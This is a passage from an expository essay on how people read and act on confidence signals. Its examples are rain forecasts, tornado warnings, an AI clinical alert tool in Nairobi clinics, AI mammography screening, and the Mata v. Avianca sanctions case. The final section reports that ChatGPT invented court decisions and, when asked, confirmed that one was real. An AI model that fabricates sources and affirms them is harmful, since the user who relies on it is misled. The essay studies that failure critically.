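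Defenders of inflation can reply that many users never learn the outcomes. The tenant may ask about eviction once and never find out whether "ten days" was right. The inflated number keeps its effect on her only because she can't discover that it is false. The objection that inflation stops working is therefore weakest for users like her, but their inability to check the number also makes the objection that it deceives them strongest.

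Coarsening largely avoids this cycle. A specialist who keeps track of applicants marked "above 50%" will find that most of them repay, as the message implies, so she has nothing to correct. She may still stop trusting the category after a few defaults, but ten applications per condition were too few to test that. If the developer later moves the boundary to 70%, the message will read "above 70%", so she can see that its meaning has changed.

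## Evidence from systems in use and from surveys

The experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, usually with a few cents at stake. Outside the laboratory, misreading a signal can lead to a death, and the outcome may take years to appear. Weather forecasts and storm warnings have the longest record of public use.

### A rain forecast that people misread

Meteorologists can check their forecasts against the weather every day, and rain probabilities are a standard example of good calibration. A "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means some rain falls on three out of ten days like tomorrow.

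In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). The choices were rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose 30% of days, but only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was 30% of the time. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who led a study of 450 American college students, estimated that about half of people understand such a forecast.

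Under both wrong readings, rain is certain and only its place or duration is unknown, but these readings hardly affected what people said they would do. When asked at what probability of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, people who chose the correct reading, days, said 56% on average, those who chose time said 54%, and those who chose region said 51%. People can learn when to take an umbrella without learning what the percentage means, which may explain why they learned so little about this from years of seeing such forecasts.

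Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the problem to the forecast's wording, which doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem from Prozac. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have a problem, but many patients thought that they would have one in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The label "80% confident" above a page of a chatbot's legal advice is ambiguous in the same way, since a reader could take it to mean that four-fifths of the page is right. The frequency sentence in Cao and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment avoided this ambiguity by specifying which cases it counted.

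### Tornado warnings and false alarms

Tornado warnings are an unreliable signal. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of warnings over five years were false alarms by that definition. A warning may still be worth obeying, because sheltering takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent.

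Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other measured factors held constant. The estimates varied with the area and period they used to calculate the rate.

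These figures fit the idea that people stop responding after too many false alarms, but they don't show anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

Surveys disagree about whether false-alarm rates predict behaviour. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a severe storm and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether they had taken protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that it did not. The link between false alarms and deaths is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

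Forecasters can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they issue a warning. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said forecasters had done this in recent years while their skill stayed the same, so they missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover. Like relabelling a confidence score, moving the threshold adds no information. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time matter about equally for casualties, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by improving one at the expense of the other.

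A chatbot that adds "consult a lawyer" to every answer may teach users to ignore the advice, much as false tornado warnings may teach people not to take shelter. But tornado warnings are easier to judge afterward, because everyone in a town can see by evening whether a tornado came, and one agency issues all the warnings and publishes its error rates. A tenant who asks a chatbot a legal question asks it once and may never learn whether the answer was right. She can call the court to check, though, while someone who hears a siren has no time to investigate.

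### Coloured alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. Its model, GPT-4o, returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but may then ignore.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the tool. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of the visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often they found an error, by the last colour the software gave:

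| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Error rates followed the intended order of the colours for history, diagnosis and treatment, but the colours did not indicate whether clinicians had ordered the right tests. A third of the treatments marked green still contained an error. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Random disagreement of that kind makes the differences between colours look smaller, so the signal may be somewhat better than it appears here.

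At first, the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Those who saw them left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who were not shown the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, refined its thresholds and coached clinicians. Penda also told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

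The benefit to care also seems to have grown. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be chance. In the next seven weeks, they made 13% fewer. This fits the idea that a signal and its users' attention each make the other more useful. But Penda changed the software and coached the clinicians at the same time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The rankings also rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, and the physicians judged only written records, so some of the gain may reflect better notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

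Small features of the display mattered too. An early version showed nothing when the software found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. With the green tick, they knew they could go on. Early versions also produced too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but clinicians would have had to change how they wrote notes too drastically to act on every such alert, so Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts.

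Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but did not fall similarly among those without it. The alerts partly served as feedback on the clinicians' own habits, which the confidence scores in most experiments could not provide.

A later trial in the same network added no incentives to use the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients of 103 randomly assigned clinicians. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

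The panel gave all but 82 of the 1,000 alerts one of its two best ratings, so at least 150 of the 232 alerts that clinicians ignored contained advice the panel approved of. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to the alerts unjustified. This is far more than the share of alerts they ignored, so the panel must also have counted many cases of partial compliance as mistakes. The clinicians' more common error was failing to make full use of good advice, whereas people in laboratory studies often follow wrong advice from a chatbot.

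Clinicians who did not act on an alert had reasons that laboratory participants lack. A clinician may already have explained the treatment to the patient when the alert appears, and Korom and colleagues report that changing it then can be uncomfortable. She may therefore believe the alert and still leave the prescription unchanged, which is an error of decision rather than belief.

The trial found no clear effect on patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

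### Mammograms that the AI is sure about

German breast-screening centres have used an AI that gives radiologists a signal only when its confidence is high. It tags a little over half of mammograms as clearly normal and leaves most of the rest untagged. If a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal but the AI has rated it highly suspicious, the AI then raises an alert, which the radiologist can accept or reject.

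*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts from the AI and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 women being called back for further tests, and 204 of them had cancer.

Radiologists could also overrule a normal tag. They called back 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 women called back, compared with one for every three after an accepted alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, screening with AI would still have found about 17% more cancers than screening without it, almost the same as the actual gain, and would have called back 15% fewer women.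 The radiologists' second look at these cases therefore added little overall, although it was important for the 20 women whose cancers it found.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those the AI rated highly suspicious. Like the fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o, they spent less time when the AI was confident that nothing needed their attention. Normal mammograms are probably also quicker to read, so the tag can't explain the whole difference.

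The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to judge. If none of those women had cancer, the radiologists rejected only false alarms. If cancer was as common among those women as among the women whose alerts were accepted, the radiologists did no better than chance and missed about 219 cancers. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer to every question, but a screening centre rarely investigates a woman whom its radiologists have cleared, so only later diagnoses can settle this.

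A Swedish study gives a hint that radiologists may be too sceptical. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists discussed every mammogram that either a human reader or the AI had flagged:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women called back | Cancer among those called back | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
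| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

The AI's flags led to twice as many cancers found per flag as a single radiologist's, even though radiologists acted on the AI's flags a third as often. Stricter selection can't explain this difference. Calling back only the most worrying of the AI's cases raises the share with cancer among those called back, but it can't increase the number of cancers found per flag.

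The German radiologists also chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. Some read the cases tagged as normal in the AI's software and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because the AI's software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this and found that AI support raised the detection rate from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women. The company also updated its AI models three times during the study, so the signal changed while radiologists were getting used to it.

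Radiologists have little chance to learn from their mistakes the way Li and Steyvers' participants did. The relevant errors are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on a randomised Swedish trial of 105,915 participants in which an AI helped to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the interval cancer rate as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. At the lower rate, 10,000 screenings would produce about 16 such errors, spread over two years, whereas the participants who learned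 to read an overconfident signal saw about 25 errors in nine minutes.

### What people say about a system

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover far more people, but stated trust is a poor measure of reliance, partly because it is usually an average. A user who follows 80 of 100 answers can truthfully say that she trusts the system most of the time, whether she chooses which ones to follow at random or by their confidence scores.

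People may also respond to a system's record without being able to describe it accurately. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted what people did but not how frequent they thought false alarms were. Nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false, and people defined a false alarm in many ways. A survey of only people's impressions of the warnings would have missed the connection between the actual rate and behaviour.

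At Penda, 36 of the 57 clinicians with AI Consult answered a survey. All of them said that the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". Clinicians who ignored the tool may have been less likely to respond. Even if the answers are typical, they are compatible with the later finding that clinicians fully followed only a fifth of red alerts, because a clinician can value a tool for the few mistakes it catches and still dismiss much of its advice.

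In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, many respondents saw false positives as a major practical barrier. When few patients have a condition, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, so the complaint may be justified even if the software works well. The survey recorded perceptions, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists had begun to dismiss correct alerts as well.

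Records of chatbot use have the opposite weakness, because they capture little of what people do outside the chat. A log can show that the tenant asked a follow-up question, but if she closes the window, it can't show whether she accepted "ten days" or called the court.

### Invented court cases

Court records sometimes preserve the whole sequence from an AI's answer to a person's decision to rely on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in a New York federal court, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and, in a March 2023 filing, cited several court decisions it had invented. Judge Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion that June and the lawyer's testimony describe what went wrong.

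The confidence signal failed first, because ChatGPT supplied made-up case names and citations in the usual legal form, with nothing to distinguish them from real ones. When the lawyer asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT said yes. Nobody recorded the model's internal confidence, but repeating the original request in fresh conversations might have exposed the problem, as it did with Kalai's birthday.

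The lawyer then misread the signal because he took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and did not imagine that it could make up a case. So when he couldn't find one of the decisions elsewhere, he supposed that it was unpublished or under appeal rather than invented. A second lawyer signed the filing without checking the citations. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find the cases, but the two men stood by them for weeks. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

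A more accurate confidence signal might have prevented the error, and so might a habit of looking up every citation. Lawyers could already look up citations at the time, and doing so would have worked whether or not ChatGPT's confidence signals were accurate. We can't tell from this case how often lawyers check, because the error was discovered only when the other side looked for the decisions, and lawyers who catch an invented case before filing leave no public record.
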